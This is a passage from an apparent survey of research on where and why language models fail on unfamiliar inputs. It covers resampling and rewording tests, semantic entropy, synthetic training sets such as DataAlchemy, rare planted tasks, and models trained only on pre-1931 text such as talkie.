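More samples per question shrink only the second term. To shrink the first, the tester needs more questions.

To estimate the margin of error, Li and colleagues resample whole scenarios. They draw 100 scenarios at random from their 100, allowing repeats and keeping each scenario's answers together, and recalculate the score. They do this 10,000 times and measure the spread of the results. Their main score is the chance that a model takes a hidden requirement into account when the requirement applies, minus the chance that it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.70.

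Scores on small groups of questions need care because a few answers can change them a lot. Tang found that thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics questions by 26.7 points, and suggests that models can overthink. But the category has only five questions, with three answers each, so the drop amounts to four answers out of 15.

### Semantic entropy and confident errors

All these scores need an answer key. In the paper that supplied the sotorasib example, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) presented semantic entropy, a four-step method for finding unstable answers without one.

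1. Sample several answers to the same question, for instance ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Give each group a probability, either by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in it or by counting them.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each group.

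If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If six name KRAS G12C as the drug's target and four name G12D, it is 0.97 bits. Without the grouping step, ten wordings of one answer would count as ten different answers and score 3.3 bits. Counting is sometimes the only option in step 3, because some models reject requests for their probabilities, according to UK AISI's documentation.

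A high score suggests the model is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 was when it gave three different dates for one birthday. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors like these and excluded errors that a model makes consistently.

The car wash results show how much that can leave out, since entropy is zero whenever a model repeats the same answer, right or wrong. The only possible answers were "walk" and "drive", so anyone can calculate the entropy from Wunderlich's counts. It is zero for 38 of the 53 models, and 33 of those were wrong every time. The 15 models with mixed answers were right 37% of the time, compared with 13% for the 38 with stable answers, so on this question low entropy went with more errors. That pattern probably wouldn't hold for ordinary questions, since this one became famous because models failed it.

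### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

A model may repeat an error because it lacks the information, or because it has it but doesn't use it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these two causes in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions. They first drew six answers to each question with a plain prompt. They counted a question as unknown to the model if none of the six contained the right answer, counted it as known if all six did, and set aside the rest.

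They then asked the known questions again with altered prompts. The mildest change added an instruction to be factual and precise and one worked example. The models still got 4% to 12% of the known questions wrong. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but now called it a pentagon. The harshest change put three questions with wrong answers before the real one, and the models missed 11% to 24%.

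Finally, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by adding another instruction to be factual to the start of the prompt. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and setting, but only 1% to 3% of those on unknown ones. Part of this gap comes from how they chose the questions, because a model that has already given the right answer six times out of six is likely to recover it under many changes of prompt. This also makes rewording a useful test, because a model that gives the right answer under another wording had enough training exposure to produce it. Facts that appeared once or never in the training data would probably fall in the unknown group.

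The errors on known questions also differed between models. Among questions that both models in a pair knew, the two models shared only 10% to 36% of the errors that at least one of them made. If a common gap in web text had caused these errors, the models would probably have shared more of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure on the car wash question fits the same pattern. When the model answered the plain prompt wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo concedes that the follow-up question was leading, but the corrections still show that the model could connect washing a car with bringing it along.

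In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote 1,145 requests based on plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining to go along on 54.8% of the requests. GLM-5.1 did so on 27%, and on another 44% it pointed out the problem but went along with the plan. The researchers kept the requests that made a model fail, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

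When Wu, Xue and colleagues removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models often supplied it. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but failed to apply it. However, they ran this check on cases in which the model had pointed out the problem before carrying on, so it probably had the knowledge. The check is less informative about requests that a model carried out without comment.

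### Drift towards a default answer

Other researchers have looked for signs of an unfamiliar input in the answers themselves, and one proposed sign is drift towards a fixed answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets, seven of them image datasets, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data by varying amounts. They measured the difference by how easily another network could tell the test inputs from the training data.

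As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the best constant guess, which is the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same one for every input. For a network trained on equal numbers of the ten digits, that is a 10% probability for each digit. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms largely determined the output. The pattern did not hold for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which people design to fool a network.

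Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Meta's open model Llama 2 7B. They varied only the answers attached to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. In one multiple-choice version, those answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over all four options, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

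The default could also be "I don't know". When the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions had that answer, the model gave it more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers went to randomly chosen questions, familiarity made no difference. Reinforcement learning could also set the default. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions when a right answer earned two points, a wrong one lost three and abstaining scored zero, but it guessed when abstaining also lost three points.

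This makes the default hard to use as a warning sign, since an outsider who doesn't know how a company fine-tuned its model doesn't know which answer to look for. Another problem is that the Llama 2 experiments defined unfamiliar questions as those the model did badly on before fine-tuning, which could include common but difficult questions. A model can also give a fixed answer to a well-known question. Three months after the car wash question spread, Horrocks found that four GPT models with thinking off gave the same wrong answer to it, word for word.

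### From invention to repetition

The other proposed pattern is that models break down in a fixed order. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list 25 items where far fewer exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. The lists almost always began with correct items, continued with invented ones and ended by repeating earlier items.

Longer prose, such as biographies of obscure people, broke down more gradually. Degenerate text, which rephrases earlier statements or repeats a pattern with small changes, came between invention and exact repetition. Ivgi and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its total length. Wikipedia biographies typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, while the output of weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

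Larger models, models with more pretraining and instruction-tuned models (those fine-tuned on examples of following instructions) generally repeated less and invented more. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, had the same effect. When the questions were about people who don't exist, invented items were about 15% of the output in models with under a billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones. Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest models tested, was a partial exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject.

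Repetition is therefore a weak warning sign in more capable models, which tend to make up plausible answers before they start repeating themselves. The order of these failures also doesn't show that a prompt was unfamiliar. Ivgi and colleagues built their main test from facts that are very common on the web, so the models failed because they ran out of true answers. Neither this study nor the Llama 2 experiments included a model that reasons at length before answering, so both results describe an earlier generation of models.

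### Combining resampling with rewording

Testers can narrow down the cause of an error by resampling the prompt and then rewording it, but an error that persists on one item may still be a falsehood the model learned in training. If the training text often repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model may repeat it every time, even when the question is reworded. To distinguish a learned falsehood from an out-of-distribution failure, testers also need to check whether the model fails on related prompts and what its training data contained.

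| Same prompt, repeated | After rewording | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes wrong | Still sometimes wrong | Sampling noise and an unreliable skill, or guesses at a missing fact if the wrong answers keep changing |
| Sometimes wrong | Always right | The first wording made a skill less reliable |
| Always wrong | Often right | The model had the knowledge or skill, but the first wording didn't bring it out |
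| Always wrong | Always wrong | A learned falsehood, missing information, a task that is too difficult, or an out-of-distribution failure |
| Always right | Often wrong | The model may have learned the answer to one particular wording |

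## Models trained from scratch on fully known data

To explain an error that persists both when a prompt is repeated and when it is reworded, researchers need to know what the model saw in training. The surest way to know is to write the training data themselves. They create a dataset, train a model only on that dataset, starting from random parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and then test it on items they deliberately left out.

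Researchers who create the training data themselves can set in advance how far the test items lie from it, which no other design allows. They can leave out exactly one kind of item, keep everything else the same, and know that the model didn't learn the missing skill from a stray web page. With a published corpus, researchers can measure how far a question lies from the text, but they can't choose that distance. The drawback of making the data is that the models are small and the tasks artificial.

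### Seven million small programs

Voigt and colleagues built their dataset from programs that are arithmetic formulas in one variable, x. A program can use the four basic operations, sine, cosine, exponentials, logarithms and square roots, with at most six operations. It can't contain written constants, but it can compute some, such as 0 from x − x and 1 from exp(x − x). A computer can list every such program. After the researchers removed duplicates and programs that didn't return enough valid numbers, about 7 million remained.

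The model receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and must write a program that reproduces all of them. Any program that does this counts as correct, even if it looks nothing like the one that produced the pairs.

Voigt and colleagues measured distance in behaviour by running every program on the same inputs, rescaling its outputs to a common average and spread, and compressing the result to 32 numbers. Because of the rescaling, this distance depends on a curve's shape but not its size, so x and x + x are at distance zero. They measured distance in structure by drawing each program as a tree, with the final operation at the top and the x's at the bottom, counting the small fragments in the tree, and compressing those counts to 32 numbers. Structure is a poor guide to behaviour. In a sample of shorter programs, many pairs with nearly identical trees behaved very differently.

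The first experiment kept the support fixed and changed only the density. Three models each trained on a million programs from the full collection. One training set oversampled programs with unusual curves, another oversampled unusual trees, and the third, mixed set drew evenly from all distinct behaviours. The table gives the share of test programs each model solved on the first attempt (pass@1).

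| Training set | Mixed test | Test spread over behaviour | Test spread over structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Spread over behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Spread over structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The model trained on unusual curves lost about two thirds of its score when the test used a different mix of programs. The three tests were about equally hard, at least for the model with mixed training, which scored 19% to 20% on each. A model can therefore do much worse on inputs that are rare in its training data, even when they are within the support of the training distribution.

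The second experiment, unlike the first, tested models outside the support of their training data. In each space, Voigt and colleagues found the central point, drew a boundary around the 80% of programs nearest to it, and trained a model only on programs inside the boundary. They then tested the model on new programs from both inside and outside the boundary.

When the boundary was defined by behaviour, pass@1 was 13.1% both inside and outside it. When the boundary was defined by structure, pass@1 fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. Allowing ten attempts per problem raised the share of programs solved to 41.6% inside the structural boundary and 30.5% outside it, but didn't close the gap. The models could evidently produce unfamiliar curves from familiar kinds of tree more easily than unfamiliar trees.

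Distance also mattered for individual programs. When the test programs came from a different mix than the training programs, the ones the models solved were closer on average to their nearest training example than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models interpolate between remembered examples instead of composing programs from first principles. The pattern fits that account, but it would also appear if programs in sparse parts of the space were inherently harder.

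Larger models did better, and each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of percentage points. Scores inside and outside the boundary rose together on unseen behaviour, but the gap between them widened in absolute terms on unseen structure. Extending these trends to current commercial models would be risky, because the biggest model had only eight layers and took about a day to train on one graphics card, and none of the models wrote out any reasoning before answering.

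### Unfamiliar structures may also be harder

The drop on unseen structure might instead occur because programs far from the centre are longer or more awkward, which would make them harder for any model, whatever its training.

Length alone probably isn't the reason. When Voigt and colleagues sorted the test programs by number of operations, the models solved roughly the same share at each length. In the table above, the model with mixed training did as well on the test spread over structure as on its own test, which suggests that unusual trees weren't especially hard for a model that had seen some. But that test covers the whole space, and the 13.0% comes only from the outermost fifth.

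It is also possible that the programs inside the structural boundary were unusually easy. Both models scored about 13% outside their boundaries, and their scores differed only inside them.

One could settle this by training a control model on the same number of programs, drawn from the whole space, and evaluating it on the same outer test set. A score of about 19% would mean that lack of exposure explains the drop, while about 13% would mean that the outer programs are harder even for a model trained on the whole space.

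The scoring rule lets a model solve a problem with an unfamiliar structure by writing a familiar program that behaves the same way. To prevent this, Voigt and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the shortest program for each behaviour. The relative drop on unseen structure grew to about 56%, but pass@1 was tiny, falling from about 0.4% to 0.2%. The researchers attribute the overall collapse in performance to the loss of alternative programs, but they had also cut the training set to a tenth of its former size, which could account for much of it.

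Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number puzzle to separate novelty from length. The model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Given 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, for instance, it could write 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The usual way of generating such puzzles produces some patterns far more often than others. A random generator can arrive at A + B + C + D in 120 ways but at A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Park and colleagues therefore chose the pattern first, then found numbers to fit it, so that all patterns were about equally common.

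Researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C, and every four-number pattern that extended it, from the training puzzles, then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with reinforcement learning. The model learned to use the missing patterns anyway, at the same puzzle sizes it had trained on. Qwen's pretraining included plenty of arithmetic, so the data was only partly known. The researchers checked for this and found that before reinforcement learning, the model could write the missing patterns but very rarely used them on the right puzzles.

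The same experiments show that difficulty depends heavily on the shape of the expression. When the final operation was a division with two numbers on each side, 88% of the small model's answers of that form were correct. With one number on the left and three on the right, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), only 61% were. Both forms were equally common in training, so exposure can't explain the difference. Park and colleagues think the lopsided form is harder because the model has to commit to dividing before it has worked out the divisor. If shape alone can change accuracy by 27 percentage points, the program experiment, which found a gap of about six points, needs a control for shape.

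*Debugging code world models* (2026) studies models that predict what a program will do when it runs. The models made many mistakes on code that handled text, and their accuracy fell as chains of text operations got longer. In a control that kept the chained structure but replaced the text with numbers, lists or sets, the models were reliable. The errors therefore came from handling text rather than from combining steps, and longer chains only made them more apparent.

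### Letter puzzles with a missing combination

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues can show that a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs, which their total variation bound can't. They created a set of letter puzzles called DataAlchemy. Each puzzle gives a short string and the labels of two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. The model writes the result of the first step and then the final answer. For APPL with F1 and then F2, it should write NCCY followed by CCYN.

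Small models trained from scratch on these puzzles produced exactly the correct solution 100% of the time on combinations they had trained on. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth, only 0.01% of solutions were right. When the test used an operation that was absent from training, no solutions were right.

The complete failure on operations absent from the training data is unsurprising. F1 is an arbitrary label, so a model that has never encountered it has no information linking it to a rotation, and a person would fail for the same reason.

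The failure on the fourth combination is more informative, because the model had already seen both operations in both positions. Tested on F1 followed by F1, it always got the first step right and then nearly always applied F2. This error follows from the training set, where every problem that began with F1 continued with F2. The model could therefore ignore the second label after an F1 without making a mistake in training.

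Even the rare successes seem to have been accidents. Shifting each letter of ANAN 13 places in the alphabet gives NANA, and so does moving its first letter to the end, so the wrong operation yields the right answer. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

How severe the failures look can depend on whether one grades the answers or the working. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 correctly answered every problem with F2 followed by F1, because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. Its working was always wrong, however, because it carried out the steps in the order it had learned. Zhao and colleagues then paired F2 with a new operation that reverses the string, for which the order does matter, and accuracy on the swapped order fell to zero for both answers and working.

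Difficulty can't explain some of the failures. A model trained on four-letter strings solved no three-letter problems, which should be easier, because it kept adding letters to reach the length it was trained on. Two larger pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, also failed on easier problems after the researchers fine-tuned them on two-step puzzles. Both solved every new two-step puzzle of the kind used in fine-tuning, but no one-step puzzles. On a new combination of operations, Llama solved 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%.

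### Putting the missing data back

Easier test problems can rule out difficulty as the cause of a failure only when an easier version exists. A more general test is to add the missing data and see whether the failure disappears. Zhao and colleagues trained their models further on data that included a small share of the combination they had withheld. A share of 0.00015 was enough for a model to generalise quickly to the rest. If the full set consists of every four-letter string, that is about 69 examples.

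Adding examples of a withheld combination to the training data is the strongest test of cause in this area because it directly changes what the model has seen. Any comparison between familiar and unfamiliar problems risks also being a comparison between easy and hard problems, or short and long ones. Here the test problems and the model's design stay the same, so an improvement must come from the added training. If the combination had been too difficult for the model, a few dozen examples would hardly have made it easy.

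In DataAlchemy, adding a few dozen strings fixed a region of hundreds of thousands, so the model must have learned a rule that applies to all of them. Adding a missing fact, such as a birthday, fixes only one question. The model probably knew most of the rule already, since it could rotate letters and only needed evidence that the second label mattered.

A careful version of this test needs a comparison model trained on the same number of extra examples of a familiar kind, in case further training helps by itself. The test set must also exclude the added examples.

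Recovery can also be limited to inputs similar to the added examples. In another experiment, a model had to apply familiar operations to unfamiliar strings. Training on new strings helped quickly when they were close to the test strings, but hardly helped when it took three letter changes to turn one into the other. By varying this distance, a researcher can estimate how far the benefit of each new example extends, which gives more detail about where the model fails than a single failure rate does.

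Outsiders can rarely run this test on commercial models. They can fine-tune some models on examples of a failing task, but they can't retrain one from scratch with a single kind of text added.

### Whether two operations are enough

The most serious objection to DataAlchemy is that a model trained on only two operations has very little need to learn how to combine operations in general. Two operations form only four ordered pairs, so a model can learn the three in its training set as separate routines. With 24 operations there are 576 pairs, and learning each operation once and applying them in turn is much more efficient than learning every pair separately. The experiments with string reversal don't resolve this objection, because each training set still contained only two operations.

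Researchers have since tried larger sets of operations, usually with pretrained models. Only the data used after pretraining is fully known in these experiments, so an "unseen" combination is one absent from that data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a collection of string functions one at a time, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined functions. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't practised, including longer ones than any in its reinforcement learning. Next-token training on the same data had no such effect. Since the DataAlchemy models learned by next-token training, their failure may be partly due to the training method as well as the small number of operations.

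*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar result with ordinary problems instead of strings. It joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 40% to 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, and one with 30 billion improved from 58% to 78%.

One reason may be that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to substitute familiar combinations for new ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), fine-tuned models that get a new combination wrong often reproduce one from their training data, much as the DataAlchemy models applied F2 after every F1. Reinforcement learning reduced this bias.

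However, reinforcement learning doesn't always teach composition. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often reached more than 69% accuracy on each, but they almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues similarly report in a blog post that practising single functions did not teach their model to combine them, while practising even simple combinations did. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that models need to train on combined tasks, which expose them to both the skills and how they interact.

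These results mostly agree once you account for whether the training included any combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the others. It used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Models that had the separate skills didn't improve at all unless their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

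The starting difficulty may explain the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successful attempts, and a model that has never combined two steps will almost never complete four by luck. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this with chains of four string functions. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Others first trained on worked examples of combinations, which brought them to 40–48%. Reinforcement learning then raised them to 50–61% with half the training budget. Nobody has tested whether this also explains the algebra results.

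One can't tell where a model will begin to fail by listing the combinations missing from its training data. A model trained on each operation separately may fail on a new pair of them, while a model trained on combinations of other operations may handle the same pair easily.

### Rare tasks planted in a real corpus

The experiments so far mostly concern material that is missing altogether. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied material that is present but rare, in a setting closer to normal pretraining. They trained versions of OLMo, a family of open models, on a large public text corpus. The models had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters and processed up to 210 billion tokens.

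Nobody knows how often a natural skill such as comparing numbers comes up in a corpus, because it can take so many forms. The researchers therefore invented two tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain and planted examples of them at chosen frequencies. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens as symbols. In the comparison task, the symbols had a hidden order, and the model had to learn which of two ranked higher. In the other task, the symbols stood for numbers, and the model had to learn addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Half of each task's 10,000 possible examples were available for training, and the other half tested whether the model had learned the rule or only memorised examples.

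The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch of training text (roughly 4 million tokens) to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they also solved the held-out examples. On the addition task, only larger models that saw frequent examples went from memorising to following the rule.

One model can therefore handle a prompt that another cannot, even if both trained on identical text. Knowing how often a task occurs in the data isn't enough to predict where a model will fail.

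Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as competition for space. In a simplified mathematical model, each task requires several features, which are internal quantities that the network has to represent. The value of a feature is

u = π × λ

where π is the frequency of the task and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. A network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest values.

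Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and has features that contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Multiplying each contribution by the task's share of the data gives values of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06. A rare task makes up the other 8%, and its main feature contributes 1, so its value is 0.08. A network with room for three features learns only the common task's top three, however long it trains, while a network with room for four also learns the rare task's main feature.

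The spacing between rare examples also affects how well a model learns from them. When a small network trains on a rare example, its parameters change slightly, but updates for common tasks overwrite the change before the next rare example arrives. In a larger network, more of the change survives, and the next example can build on it. The researchers tested this in OLMo by planting the same total number of examples at different intervals, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer.

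They also measured the interference directly by checking whether updates from ordinary text moved the relevant parameters along the same line as updates from the planted task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated, the average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, varying widely between batches, and almost exactly 0 in the billion-parameter model.

These results come from two artificial tasks and models far smaller than today's commercial ones. The researchers didn't test extreme frequencies or unusually long training. They found that models learn a task more easily when it appears more often in the training data, and suggest that adding examples may be cheaper than building a larger model. A larger model seems to help less when the training data lacks the material entirely. In DataAlchemy, models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters failed in similar ways on unseen combinations.

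### Models built to fail in known places

To tell what a method for finding failure regions misses, researchers need some models whose failure regions are already known. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build them. A conditional policy is a rule for behaving differently on different kinds of prompt. The researchers trained a model to imitate a mixture of these policies, then used reinforcement learning to select one of them.

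The simplest case used two policies, named Alice and Bob, and multiple-choice science questions that each began with the label A or B. Under the Alice policy, the model was to answer correctly when the label was A and refuse when it was B. The Bob policy was the opposite. Each response began with the policy's name, which showed which policy the model was following. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, followed each policy about half the time and answered 40% of questions correctly under either label.

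The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions differed only in their labels, so neither difficulty nor missing knowledge can explain the difference.

The mathematics of the mixture shows why this happens. If policy i has weight w_i and earns an average reward of r_i on the training questions, reinforcement learning changes the score that determines its weight at a rate of

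w_i × (r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Alice earns more than the average on questions labelled A, so her weight grows. Bob earns nothing there, so his shrinks. Behaviour on questions labelled B doesn't appear in the formula, which means that training does nothing to protect it.

The method also works with more complicated boundaries. One experiment used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the others. Reinforcement learning on three labels brought accuracy to about 60% on those and to zero on the rest. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions dated after its own cutoff. Training on questions labelled 2025 improved answers for 2025, and further training on 2026 improved answers for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

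In the version with years, training on questions labelled 2025 repaired the failure on them, just as a few extra strings did in DataAlchemy. But this model could already answer such questions and had learned to refuse them. A quick recovery after restoring missing data therefore shows that the training made the difference, but not whether it taught a new skill or let the model use one it already had.

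Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like these. Explicit labels also make the boundary easy to find, since a search method only has to try changing the label. In a harder version, the researchers removed the labels and used reading-comprehension questions and science questions as the two kinds of prompt. Reinforcement learning on either kind still reduced accuracy on the other to zero, so a search method would have to use the content of the questions to find where the model stops answering.

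## Models trained only on text from before a fixed date

Researchers can also set a known boundary in real text by choosing a cutoff date. However large the corpus, text from before 1931 should contain no account of the Second World War and no programs in Python, which was released in 1991. Because the developer chooses the date before testing the model, nobody can move the boundary afterwards to fit the errors. Testers can tell whether an event falls before or after the date without searching billions of words.

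Several groups have built such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Among the earlier families it lists, TiMaGPT has twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and Ranke-4B has 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models in the same family with neighbouring cutoffs shows what the extra years of text added. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a single system whose cutoff can change with each question. They trained separate components on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024, and the system ignores every component whose slice ends after the question's date. This cut errors involving future knowledge by up to 15%.

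### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web text.

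They planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in summer 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### How surprisal changes after the cutoff

Levine and colleagues used surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, to see how well talkie anticipates later events. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so a token with a one-in-eight chance has 3 bits. To compare texts of different lengths, they divided the total by the number of bytes, which for plain English is the number of characters:

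bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p / number of bytes

Surprisal was calculated for nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged by decade. It rose after 1930, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, made a similar measurement with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Talkie's base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones. For a 60-character description, the difference is 28 bits, which makes the text about 270 million times less probable.

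Luo and colleagues also tested TypewriterLM, their own 7.24-billion-parameter model, trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Surprisal rose around each historical model's cutoff. This is good evidence that missing text causes the rise, because if descriptions of later events were just harder to predict, the curves would all have risen at the same date. However, part of the rise may come from the dates themselves, because the scores included the year as well as the description, and a year such as 1964 rarely occurs in old text.

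The curve bends over decades even though the training data stops on a single day, most likely because most things in the news change slowly. An event in 1932 mostly involves people, countries and institutions that newspapers had already described at length in the 1920s. By the 1960s, the descriptions of events include new countries, spacecraft and computers. Once most of the names and terms are new, another decade makes the descriptions only slightly less familiar, which would explain why the curve levels off.

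Other factors make the rise in surprisal at the cutoff less sharp. Luo and colleagues found that surprisal began to rise shortly before the cutoff, perhaps because people go on writing about an event for decades. A corpus that ends in 1913 probably contains more about 1870 than about 1912. Any later text included by mistake would also make the first years after the cutoff less surprising. Although talkie's data covers no events after 1930, many events of the 1930s are similar to ones it does cover.

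A cutoff also doesn't control how much text comes from each earlier period. *Chronologic* (2026) found that talkie was only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. The model's training data probably contains more text from later years, when publishers produced more books, and its imitations of 19th-century prose tend to sound too modern.

### Learning Python from examples in the prompt

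Programming is further from talkie's training data than a new war or election, because digital computers didn't exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval, a test of Python programming, to pairs of models of increasing size, with one model in each pair trained on pre-1931 text and the other on the web. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then the start of a new function and a description of what it should do. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem (pass@100).

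The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose web data includes code. They improved slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small edits to an example in the prompt.

In the problem called decode_shift, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that reverses it. Counting a as position 0, the encoding function computes

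new position = (position + 5) mod 26

The letter x moves from position 23 to 28, which wraps around to 2, the position of c. Talkie copied this function and changed the plus sign to a minus. To decode c, its version computes 2 − 5 = −3, which Python wraps around to 23, the position of x.

Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Talkie found the one change that reverses the operation, but the answer also depends on a detail of Python that it had little chance to learn. Python evaluates −3 mod 26 as 23, whereas C gives −3, so the same edit would fail in C for the encoded letters a to e.

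The scoring is also generous, because a model that made this edit in only 3% of its attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. A problem whose solution differed from the example by more than one character would better test whether the model understands inverses.

The vintage models' failures at Python persist over many attempts, cover most of a test and involve material that is almost certainly absent from their data. But the twins' data differs from theirs in more than code, so comparing the models doesn't isolate the effect of the missing code. Adding code to a vintage model is a more direct test. *talkie-1930-coder* is a version of talkie fine-tuned on 100,000 records of software repair. Over five runs, it solved an average of 20 out of 446 tasks (4.48%) from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bugs. The score is low, but these tasks are much harder than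 one-line functions, so the added data almost certainly taught the model something it had lacked.

### Scanning errors and old-fashioned prose

Talkie also did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half. They suspect the rest comes from scanning errors and the mix of subjects in old text. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

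Scanning errors matter because all the text came from paper. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on pre-1931 texts that conventional software had transcribed from page images. For the same amount of computation, these models achieved only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text, which puts information from after the cutoff date into the training data.

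The wording of a modern test can also put a model trained only on old text at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues separated topic from wording using HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. They first removed questions that required knowledge from after 1800, leaving timeless topics such as cooking and fishing. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in 1800s prose, keeping the difficulty the same.

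| Model | All questions | Timeless topics | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-1900 (cutoff 1900) | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM (cutoff 1913) | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie (cutoff 1930) | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |

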